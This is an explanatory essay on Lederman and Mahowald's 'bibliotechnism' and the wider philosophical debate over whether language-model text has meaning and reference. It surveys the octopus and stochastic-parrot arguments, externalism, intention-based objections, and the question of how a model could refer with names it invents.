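# Lederman and Mahowald on whether language models are libraries or librarians, and the debate over what model text means

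## The dispute the paper entered

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing to predict which word is likely to come next. It produces text by predicting one word after another. Suppose a model prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564". An English speaker will read this as a true statement about the poet. But the model has had no contact with anyone who knew Shakespeare, and it may not have been trying to tell anyone anything. Does the sentence mean something when a model prints it, or does it only seem to mean something to people who read English?

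In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, both at the University of Texas at Austin, connected this question about the sentence to one about the model. They asked whether a model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, or has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own, as a librarian does. Philosophers call such states attitudes. Linguists and computer scientists had already been arguing for some years about whether model text means anything, and the paper is easiest to understand as a contribution to that argument.

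### Words, tokens and speakers

A token is one particular occurrence of a word or sentence. If someone writes "Shakespeare" five times on a blackboard, the board holds five tokens of one word. Everyone agrees that the English sentence about Shakespeare's birth has a meaning. The dispute is about whether the token of it that the model produced has one too. Lederman and Mahowald judge that if wind happened to blow sand into the shape of the same sentence, those marks would mean nothing.

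There is also a difference between a speaker referring to someone and a word doing so. Marlowe might refer to Queen Elizabeth in conversation, but her name printed on a page also refers to her, long after everyone in the conversation is dead. Reference here is the relation between a name and the thing it stands for. Lederman and Mahowald simplify by assuming that only proper names refer, though many other expressions have meaning. A printed "Shakespeare" might therefore refer to the poet even though the model that printed it was not referring to anyone. Much of the earlier debate is about what models understand, and answering that question does not automatically settle what their printed words mean.

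### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known statement of the sceptical case is Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intentions, the things speakers want to get across to an audience. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use e to evoke i. Understanding e means working back from it to i.

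In each language, a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with standing meanings, which stay constant from one occasion to the next. A speaker with intention i picks an expression whose standing meaning s suits the occasion. The listener recovers s from the expression, then guesses at i using what they know about the situation and the speaker. This can take considerable guesswork. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person can't work out from the name's standing meaning alone that they should put a hand inside their coat.

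Both relations involve things outside language. Intentions are about windows, bank accounts and imagined worlds, and standing meanings need some way of being true or false of a world. The argument is that a model's training text contains the expressions but not the intentions or standing meanings, so it does not carry enough signal to learn either relation, and adding more text of the same kind would not help.

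Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it repeats something B used to say, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with that. But when a bear chases A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, O cannot help.

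The last scene no longer predicts how chatbots behave. Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots in 2026 give sensible advice about bears. That does not refute the argument, because it covers only systems that learn from form alone, and today's chatbots have usually had human feedback and often pictures as well. Bender and Koller allowed from the start that such extra data could teach some meaning. They also made a more damaging concession, about a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub and must then run a program. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get partial grounding from these tests, provided its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Given that concession, it matters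 a lot what a body of text contains, and the "in principle" in their conclusion is harder to apply to real training data.

Even if the octopus understands nothing, it is a further claim that his messages mean nothing. Bender and Koller make something like this further claim. In their telling, O's messages do not make sense, and A makes sense of them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea that readers supply the sense. Most of the paper concerns the harms of ever larger models, including energy use and bias, but one section asks why people take model output for meaningful text. It argues that people interpret language by building a picture of whoever produced it, including what that person believes and wants to convey. They do this for strangers and absent writers, and even when no person produced the text. On the paper's account, a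 language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the coherence they see in the result.

They worried about practical harm. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, and readers attributed to the man an intention he never had.

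The point about readers does not by itself show that model text is meaningless. Readers do the same interpretive work on a letter from a friend, and nobody infers that the letter is meaningless. The argument therefore depends on the other premise, that the model has no communicative intention for readers to recover. Bender, Gebru and colleagues support this premise by saying that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine has no ability to do so. The first of these claims is about how models learn, while the second is close to the claim in dispute.

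### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) attacked the sceptics' idea of meaning. Steven Piantadosi is a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill worked at the AI company DeepMind. They read the octopus test as assuming that reference fixes meaning, which they think is false of people. "Justice" means something though there is no object to point to, and so does "aphid-sized accordion", though no such accordion exists. A treaty stays in force after someone burns the paper, so the word "treaty" does not just refer to the paper.

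Their main example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass, or be microscopic, or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the term has considered all of these cases in advance, so it cannot get its meaning from a list of the things it applies to. The cases share a role instead. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, the concept of a stamp changed too, without anyone having to be told. This view is conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that reference is an optional part of its role.

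Text could then teach a fair amount of meaning, because human conceptual roles produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon. They also borrow a result from the study of dynamical systems, that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a one-dimensional record of it. They consider it an empirical question whether language models do anything similar, and think that answering it requires examining how a model's internal states relate to each other, not just its training data or architecture. They cite work in which a model trained on text recovered key features of the geometry of colours. On this view, the octopus has only part of a concept, like a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O.

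The reply is good for "justice" and "stamp" but weaker for "Shakespeare". A stamp is whatever does a certain job, so its relations to paying and posting largely determine what counts as one. Nothing comparable determines who Shakespeare was. A model may link the name to plays, Stratford and 1564, but we still have to explain why the name refers to that man rather than to whoever best fits the associations. The reply also doesn't quite address Bender and Koller's position, since they defined meaning by communicative intentions and not by reference alone.

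Piantadosi and Hill discuss intentions separately and briefly. In one sense, an utterance has intent if it comes from an internal representation of what it means, and they accept that models have intent in this sense. In another sense, intent requires planning to achieve something by speaking. They think large models probably do this too, though implicitly and less well than people. They give little support for this suggestion, but it matters because it denies the premise of the parrot argument.

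*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sceptical case and the replies to it as an open debate. It cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, uses the relational view of meaning to dismiss the demand for grounding altogether. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that model outputs lack literal meaning because it requires certain kinds of intention that models cannot plausibly have.

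### From cultural technology to bibliotechnism

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik objected to the terms of much of this debate. In a Wall Street Journal essay of July 2022, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), she wrote of language models that "intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for understanding them". She considered them cultural technologies, like writing, print, libraries and internet search, which pass information from one group of people to another. In her view, asking whether GPT-3 is intelligent is like asking whether the University of California's library is. She made the same argument at the main computational linguistics conference the following summer, in *Large Language Models as Cultural Technologies* (Gopnik, 2023).

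Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) explored the idea experimentally in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They described models as powerful imitation engines and tested whether the models of the time could discover new tools and new causal structures, as children do. Based on the results, they suggested that models may need more than large amounts of text and images to innovate in this way.

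Lederman and Mahowald adopted the idea and strengthened it. They call their version bibliotechnism, from the Greek words for "book" and "skill". Its two defining claims are that language models are cultural technologies and that they do not have beliefs, desires or intentions. They acknowledge that the second claim "requires expanding Gopnik's position". Someone who says that agency is the wrong category can decline to answer when asked whether a model believes anything, but a bibliotechnist has to answer no. This goes further than denying that models are intelligent, since on many philosophical views spiders and fish have beliefs and desires. The January 2024 preprint had put the view more loosely, saying that models are not agents and are "just" cultural technologies.

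People routinely explain what humans and animals do by what they believe and want, and the same explanations come naturally for language models. Because bibliotechnism denies that models have beliefs and desires, its defenders need another explanation that works about as well. If a model only transmits what people have already put into words, any meaning in its output, including the sentence about Shakespeare, must come from human text, much as a photocopy's meaning comes from the original page. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning, and contrast it with the basic meaning of tokens that an agent with attitudes produces directly.

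Lederman and Mahowald argue that most model text, including sentences nobody has written before, can get its meaning derivatively from human text, so its novelty is no objection to bibliotechnism. Names that a model invents for new things are harder to explain this way, because no human text used those names for those things. They would be easy to explain if models had attitudes, so they are some evidence that models do, at least on interpretationism, the view that a system has attitudes if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well.

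This puts them at odds with Hattiangadi and Schoubye on two points. If the first half of the thesis is right, a model's words can mean something even if the model has no intentions. The second half is a reason to doubt that models lack intentions.

### Where the paper sits, and its record

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen maps the debate by separating inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which connects text to the world. He reads Bender and Koller as granting models neither kind, and Piantadosi and Hill as granting only the inferential kind, though he suspects that the two camps largely agree and are using "syntax" differently. The other groups he describes all allow some reference but disagree about its source. One attributes it to an internal model of the world whose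 structure matches the real one. Another attributes it to the chain of uses that runs from a thing, through human speakers and writers, to the training text. A third holds that only chatbots that have learned from human feedback can refer.

Søgaard places Lederman and Mahowald in the group that relies on chains of use, along with Mandelkern and Linzen. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words may refer if the model belongs to our speech community. Lederman and Mahowald fit the group only loosely, because Søgaard is sorting views about understanding and grants in a footnote that they are "arguably agnostic" about that.

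The looseness shows in Søgaard's main objection to the group, which is that causal history is too easy to come by. Two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it links slamming with doors and the other because of a spurious link between Benny and doors. Both have the same causal connection to the text, yet the first seems to understand better. The objection is fair against anyone who derives understanding from causal history. But Lederman and Mahowald derive only the meaning of the printed words from it, and two people can write the same meaningful sentence with very different degrees of understanding.

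Søgaard ends up favouring a mixed position, in which internal structure and outside history both contribute to reference. In his view, colour words get their reference more naturally from internal structure, and proper names from outside history. He therefore largely agrees with Lederman and Mahowald about where "Shakespeare" gets its reference.

Lederman and Mahowald posted their paper on arXiv in January 2024, and PhilArchive's upload history lists revisions from February and June. The *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published it that September, and according to the journal's page it was presented at EMNLP 2024, a leading conference on natural language processing. In the main text of his survey, Søgaard discusses only the first half of the argument, which concerns inherited meaning. Course slides on the Sorbonne's 2026 teaching site cover both halves, alongside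 Bender and Koller's octopus and the work of the philosopher Keith Frankish. Frankish holds that chatbots have many beliefs but only one basic desire, to keep playing what he calls the chat game.

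## How new sentences could inherit meaning from human text

According to bibliotechnism, model text has at most derivative meaning, the kind a photocopy has. Unlike photocopiers, though, language models routinely produce sentences that nobody has written before. To explain how a new sentence could still get its meaning from old ones, Lederman and Mahowald start with the photocopier and work up through very simple text generators to modern models.

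### From the photocopier to random words

Suppose a page from a biography of Shakespeare flies into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, even though nobody meant to make the copy. Lederman and Mahowald hold that this is because an appropriate causal chain runs from the new token back to the biographer's, which has basic meaning. Whole sentences on the copy keep their meaning for the same reason. The view depends heavily on which chains count as appropriate, but they don't define the term and instead judge individual cases.

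An n-gram model is a program that generates each word by sampling from the words that followed the previous n − 1 words in its training text. If n is 1,000, the previous 999 words will almost always have occurred in only one place, so the program reproduces the text from there. It is in effect a photocopier, and its output has derivative meaning.

If n is 1, the program ignores context altogether. Lederman and Mahowald picture it choosing a word-token at random from the training text, copying it, and then choosing again. Each printed word still has an original, so a printed "Shakespeare" refers to the poet. Sentences are another matter. Say that "Shakespeare" makes up one word in 100,000 of the training text, "was" one in 100, "born" one in 10,000, "in" two in 100, and "1564" one in a million. (These frequencies are illustrative.) Because each draw ignores the others, the chance that five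 draws spell out "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is the product:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 2·10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 2·10⁻¹⁹

A machine drawing a billion five-word strings every second would take about 160 years, on average, to print the sentence once. Even more rarely would all five words come, in order, from one place where an author wrote the sentence. In a training text of a billion words, the chance of that is 10⁻⁴⁵ for each such place.

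A modern model also gives any particular long sentence a tiny probability, so low probability is not itself the problem. The problem is that the program ignores word order. It gives a sentence the product of its words' probabilities, which is the same in any order, so "1564 in born was Shakespeare" is exactly as likely as "Shakespeare was born in 1564." The way people combined these words had no influence on the way the program did. Lederman and Mahowald therefore judge that each word means something but the sentence does not, even when it happens to be right. In their metaphor, the words have lost the "glue" that held them together.

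Not everyone will agree that the five randomly drawn words fail to form a meaningful sentence. On the usual view, a sentence's meaning depends on what its words mean and how they are put together, and these five words are meaningful and in the right order. Lederman and Mahowald have to reply that words can be in the right order without being put together in the sense that meaning requires. But rejecting their judgement makes bibliotechnism easier to defend, because even random draws would then sometimes produce meaningful new sentences.

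### Grammar is not enough

To show how a new sentence could inherit its structure as well as its words, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in an input sentence with a name drawn at random from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Plato was born in 1564". They judge the new sentence meaningful, even though it is false and perhaps nobody has ever thought it before. "Plato" gets its meaning from earlier uses of "Plato", and the rest of the sentence, including its structure, comes from the input.

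They explain the difference from random drawing by causal sensitivity. A system is causally sensitive to a feature of its data if its output has the feature because the data did. They offer a rough test in two parts:

- Given data with the feature, would the system reliably produce output with it?
- Given data without the feature, would it reliably produce output without it?

The name-swapper passes the test for grammatical structure, because it turns well-formed sentences into well-formed sentences and leaves scrambled ones scrambled. Lederman and Mahowald say that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal sensitivity, so it is better to treat the test as evidence of causal sensitivity than as a definition of it.

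A language model has to pass on more than grammaticality for its new sentences to inherit meaning from human text. Swapping words for others of the same grammatical category can produce "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail", an example Lederman and Mahowald take from earlier research on neural networks. The sentence as a whole is meaningless, even though it is grammatical and each of its words has a meaning.

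Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English, whether or not any particular reader does. Intelligibility isn't enough for meaning, because a sentence that the wind blows into the sand is intelligible but means nothing. For a model's output to have meaning, it must be intelligible *because* the training text was. Modern models seem to pass both parts of this test, since they overwhelmingly print intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would print gibberish. Factual errors don't count against them, because a false sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible.

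Simpler programs inherit less meaning from human text. A bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, might print "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". The model doesn't take "Shakespeare" into account when it chooses "plays", so Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole probably lacks meaning, even if some of its phrases have it. They don't say how far back a program must look for its sentences to have meaning, and there may be no sharp cutoff, since reliability comes in degrees.

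The units a system works with do not in themselves determine whether its output is meaningful. A photocopier responds to ink and not to words, and its copies are still meaningful. A program that draws single letters at random produces words only by luck, but one that chooses each letter based on the previous nine might print real words reliably, which would be evidence that it was sensitive to how letters form words in its data. This answers in advance several critics' complaint that language models split text into fragments that often don't match units of meaning. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that the software behind GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". If the model reliably puts the fragments back together into words, the split is no more of a problem than the photocopier's use of ink.

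### Does a model need to belong to a speech community?

The photocopier argument assumes that the biographer's own "Shakespeare" refers to a man the biographer never met. Semantic externalism explains how it can, by holding that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's version, people give someone a name, and others learn it from them and pass it on. Later speakers can then use the name to refer to that person even if they know almost nothing about them.

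Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to models. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence after reading it in a one-line article. Gödel proved this, so Luke's one substantive belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel instead. His text is still a false claim about Peano, because his use of the name traces back to Peano through other speakers. The ants' pattern has no such history and doesn't refer to anyone. A model trained on the same article receives the same input as Luke, strings with "particular histories of referential use". Whether its "Peano" refers then depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does. They think a model's fluent conversation counts in favour of membership, but they leave the question open. Membership may require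 at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they have no decisive argument that models have or lack one.

Lederman and Mahowald's route doesn't require a model to belong to a speech community, just as a photocopier doesn't need to belong to one to copy meaningful text. But they need intelligibility to explain how a copying device's new sentences get their meaning, because they can't assume the device has the ability, taken for granted in members of a speech community, to combine familiar words into new meaningful sentences. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that the copying route might succeed even if theirs fails.

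In *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025), the philosopher Gary Ostertag argues that a word's history is not enough to fix its reference. He starts from the principle that explaining why something is so, rather than otherwise, requires a difference between the two cases. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, an imaginary lookalike found only on another planet, because people on Earth never dealt with XYZ. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present every time anyone used the word for H₂O. Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could settle the reference, but chemists' own use of "water" varies with what they are doing. He also notes that Kripke required more than history, since each person who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives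 the name to a pet aardvark breaks the chain of speakers.

The oxygen argument is a weak objection to the photocopier analogy. Whatever makes "water" in a chemistry textbook refer to H₂O and not to oxygen, a photocopy of the textbook inherits that reference, and the photocopier doesn't have to contribute anything. Kripke's requirement applies to speakers who take up a name, which a photocopier doesn't do. The requirement does matter for Mandelkern and Linzen, who want the model to be in Luke's position. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

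Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, thinks that a model can meet Kripke's requirement without intentions. The requirement is meant to ensure that a speaker carries on an existing practice, and a model's design ensures this because training makes it use words as its training text did. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as people, since they cannot see a red ball or, perhaps, apologise. He prefers an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, on which someone who utters a Swahili sentence with an eye to its grammar, but without understanding it, has still used Swahili words with their usual meanings. Green thinks that models meet this weaker standard. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that even this requires an intention to speak the language, since a cough that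 sounds like "go" is not the word "go". He adds that he could utter the made-up name "Buguhajorishka" with perfect grammar and still not refer to a stranger who happened to have that name.

Koch seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. His model is close to a photocopier because its construction guarantees continuity with the source. But his argument covers only names and certain general terms, and it doesn't explain what makes a new string of them a sentence. Green's sensitivity to grammar can't explain this either, as the sentence about fighter hair shows.

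Baggio and Murphy reject the externalist starting point. They direct their paper at Mandelkern and Linzen but say that their critique also applies to Lederman and Mahowald. They hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's text and the ants' trail, they argue, give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference lies in what the reader's mind does with it. They consider it obvious that a model trained only on accidental ant trails would have no philosophical importance, however fluent it was. Lederman and Mahowald can agree, because nobody meant anything by the trails, which leaves the model no meaning to inherit.

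Baggio and Murphy also object that causal-history accounts of meaning work for names and words like "water" but not for "democracy" or "love". This objection does little to weaken the photocopier comparison, because a photocopied "democracy" means democracy however the word first got its meaning. Their examples of "here", "now" and "us" are harder to answer. On a photocopied diary page, "I" refers to the diarist. When a chatbot prints a new sentence containing "I", the word can inherit its general meaning, roughly "whoever is speaking", but there is no single person in the training text for it to refer to.

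Baggio and Murphy acknowledge a problem with denying reference. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, the biography's mistakes are false only under an interpretation that a reader supplies. They suggest that such text might be *about* Peano without referring to him. This may not assume any less, since we would still need to know what makes the text about Peano and not Gödel.

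### Which "bat"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that model output has no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions. Their argument begins with ambiguous words and does not depend on Bender and Koller's point that models have had no contact with the things people talk about.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she still said something false, which makes sense only if her intention settled what "bat" meant. Intentions also seem to settle what counts as "quite tall" when Sita describes a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, and who is wearing whose glasses in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses."

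So far the argument covers only ambiguous or context-dependent expressions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend it to all language by pointing out that any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages. Conventions settle what a word means in English, but something has to connect a given use of the word to those conventions rather than others. "There is something in the boot" concerns footwear in Canada and may concern a car in Britain, so the speaker must have some attitude that fixes which English this is. The attitude need not be conscious. Sita has enough of an intention if she has a separate concept for each kind of bat and a thought involving the animal concept leads her to say "bat".

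They give several reasons why models lack even this much. Splitting text into fragments loses information about which units have meaning. The same network design can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language. Training rewards the prediction of fragments, so any beliefs a model has would be about which fragments go together. When someone asks Sita the way to New York University, she draws on beliefs about the subway, whereas a model computes how fragments relate and picks one partly at random. Finally, they claim that the model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the word has in context, so even if its vectors were something like intentions, they could not determine which kind of bat it meant.

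The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. A transformer, the network design behind current models, begins by looking up a fixed vector for each fragment of text. Each layer then updates the vector at every position using information from other positions, which in a model that generates text are the earlier ones. The vector for "bat" will therefore be different after a sentence about caves than after a sentence about cricket. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that we can tell whether a model's "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird without appealing to intentions. They cite Coenen and colleagues, who found that in BERT, an early transformer from Google, the vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses.

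Hattiangadi and Schoubye can fall back on the argument that vectors, like marks, can be interpreted in countless ways, so having two clusters doesn't make one of them mean the animal. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants the vectors to serve as intentions. But on Lederman and Mahowald's account, the vectors only have to connect the printed word to the right originals, and they can do that without meaning anything, just as the electric charge on a photocopier's drum does.

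To know what a copied word means, we need to know which originals it inherits its meaning from. For the program that draws single words, the original is the exact word it drew. If that "bat" came from a zoology book, the copy means the animal. Suppose the program instead picks words using a table of word frequencies. It prints the same words with the same probabilities, but no particular "bat" in the text is the original of a "bat" it prints. Language models are more like the program with the table. Each passage of training text slightly adjusts many of the model's numbers, and thousands of earlier uses of the word usually influence each new "bat". Lederman and Mahowald put "copied" in quotation marks when they apply it to language models, but they don't discuss this problem.

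Lederman and Mahowald's counterfactual test suggests how a word in a new sentence could inherit its meaning from human text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a chatbot that answers a question about flying mammals with "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here, and that readers pick the animal because it makes the answer useful. But if we removed all the writing about the animal from the training text, the model would be very unlikely to produce this sentence. If we removed all the writing about cricket and baseball, it would probably still produce it. The model's use of "bat" here therefore depends causally on people's use of the word for the animal, however readers interpret the sentence.

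Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases provides some support for this answer. Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the original speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report, so a person can pass on a word's meaning without selecting it. They consider such cases rare and would add that Sita at least intends to defer to the speaker, but the photocopier example shows that this intention isn't always needed.

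Causal history sometimes won't settle what a word means. If a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with nothing before it, human uses of both senses of "bat" may have contributed. Green discusses a similar case, a model whose training text mentions both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis the shipping magnate. He says that context will often show which man is meant, and that otherwise the name is ambiguous. That seems right, and ambiguity is a much weaker result than meaninglessness, since "bat" can still mean only the animal or the piece of sports equipment. The problem is greater with "she", "her" and "quite tall" in a story that the model has just made up. No original text determines whom "she" refers to, and these words inherit only their standing meaning, the one they have on every occasion.

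### Can a sentence mean what nobody meant?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer Lederman and Mahowald directly. They accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, but only because it preserves what Carson meant, which a careless enough copy by hand would not do. They then raise a dilemma about intelligibility. If understanding a sentence requires agreeing with its producer about what it means, nobody can understand model output, because the producer meant nothing. If it doesn't, intelligibility is too easy to achieve, since any string is intelligible in some possible language. Readers would then supply only an "ersatz" meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker had produced the words.

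Neither half of the dilemma is decisive. Lederman and Mahowald require intelligibility in English, not just in some possible language. They already grant that an intelligible string can be meaningless, and they say the causal link to human text supplies the meaning that intelligibility doesn't guarantee. A reader of the photocopy agrees with Carson, not with the photocopier, so understanding can't always require agreement with the immediate producer.

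Hattiangadi and Schoubye's last objection uses the counterfactual test against those who proposed it. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and the statistics of the text had stayed the same, the model would have learned the same weights and printed the same strings. They conclude that the model must be sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

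The photocopier fails this test too, because it would make the same copy from a page of English* as from a page of English with the same marks. We still take the copy of an English* page to mean what the page meant in English*, and Lederman and Mahowald can treat the model in the same way. The imagined change also affects only what the sentences mean, not whether they are intelligible, since speakers of English* understand their own text.

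The photocopier example doesn't settle whether new sentences have meaning, because a photocopied sentence already has an author who meant it. The words and structure of "Plato was born in 1564" come from people who meant something by them, but nobody meant the sentence as a whole. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it therefore has no literal meaning. This is a difficulty for their view because the sentence looks false, and a sentence that means nothing can't be false.

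## Names that a model invents

A name that a model copies can refer to someone because people have already used that name for them. When a model makes up a name, it has no earlier uses to copy, which raises the question of how the name could refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem and regard it as a serious challenge to bibliotechnism.

### Marion Starlight and the picture

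Lederman and Mahowald's first example is a guessing game. The user asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them under that name. The model was never to reveal the real name, which the user would try to guess. It chose "Marion Starlight" and described someone born in the 18th century who wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and played a critical role in the Revolution. This person grew increasingly paranoid, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety, which was in charge during the Reign of Terror, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. They stipulate that the model succeeds at the task only if no text in its training data already used the name for him.

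In Lederman and Mahowald's second example, which they consider more powerful, a model uses keyboard characters to draw a picture it has never seen before, names the parts, and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it calls a triangle at the top "Zorp". No human text could have used "Zorp" for that triangle, because the triangle didn't exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald don't report running this task, but they argue that it is well within models' abilities. They cite earlier studies in which models produced and edited pictures by writing code, and used words for directions and colours in unfamiliar arrangements.

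The direct evidence is therefore one transcript from one model, with no success rate and no check that the name was new. This would be a serious weakness in an experiment, but a philosophical problem needs only one clear case, and models in 2026 can certainly label their own drawings. The more important weakness is that Marion Starlight is not a very clear case.

The listed facts don't single out Robespierre. His allies Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon were also born in the 18th century, sat on the Committee of Public Safety, and were guillotined with him on 28 July 1794. The paranoia fits Robespierre's reputation best, but the pamphlet doesn't fit any of the three especially well. Saint-Just's best-known early work was a long satirical poem that mocked the monarchy among other targets, and Robespierre's early pamphlet on his home province of Artois attacked its local assembly.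 Camille Desmoulins was famous for pamphlets of this kind, but he died in April 1794, before Thermidor.

If the name refers to whoever fits the description best, Robespierre is probably the referent, but only by a narrow margin. If it refers to whomever the model picked, we need to know whether the model had picked anyone. To test this, someone could stop the transcript after the last fact, ask the model who Marion Starlight is, and repeat this many times. Answers split between Robespierre and Saint-Just would suggest that the model hadn't settled on either. Unanimous answers would be weaker evidence that it had picked someone, since a reader who had picked nobody would probably say Robespierre too.

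It would also help to know where the facts came from. Suppose the model would have printed this list without any writing about Saint-Just, but not without human writing about Robespierre. The list would then be about Robespierre, just as a model's "bat" can be about the animal, whether or not the model picked anyone.

### Do models coin words?

Later experiments show models coining words, though mostly not names for individuals. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) had four copies of a model talk over twelve episodes about situations for which Koreans had coined a word. The instructions did not ask for a new word. They then questioned each copy separately and counted a word as coined if at least two copies shared it.

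The three models in this comparison coined words in 8–24% of sessions when the copies simply talked. Giving the copies personalities and a social setting raised this to 38–84%, and adding a neutral reminder of how Korean forms words raised it to 88–94%. With all these additions, GPT-3.5 Turbo never coined a word, while commercial models from 2025 and 2026 did so in 65–100% of sessions.

These words stand for kinds of situation and often combine or shorten existing Korean words, so they may get much of their meaning from their parts. It is also hard to be sure that a coinage is new. In 47% of sessions, groups of GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the word that Koreans had coined, even though Kim and colleagues used only words that the model could not define when shown them alone. The model may have partly memorized the words, or the same situation may lead people and models to the same word.

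*Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the picture example. It proposes a system in which two agents observe the same unfamiliar thing and must agree on a word for it that exists in no human language.

Other naming experiments give the models less freedom. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), one agent makes up codes of a fixed length for coloured shapes, using a fixed set of letters. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tests whether models that process images adopt nonsense names they are given. In a game designed by Ashery and colleagues, agents only choose names from a list. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), groups of up to 200 agents settled on a shared name from as many as 26 options. Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data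 leakage* (2025) that the same behaviour could come from the models' training data. None of these experiments has a model rename a particular person.

### Whose intention could fix the name?

Lederman and Mahowald take a standard account from Kripke, on which a person who introduces a name must intend to use it to refer to a particular individual. Kripke said the person could pick out the individual by pointing or by a description. If models had intentions, they could introduce names in the same way. A bibliotechnist must attribute the intention to a human instead, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

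The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers, is critical because it holds the model's words to human standards. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without feedback training also produce apparently meaningful text, and conjecture that such models could do the naming task well enough. Grindrod agrees in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that it would be odd for such a marginal procedure to make the difference, since GPT-3 was already impressive without it.

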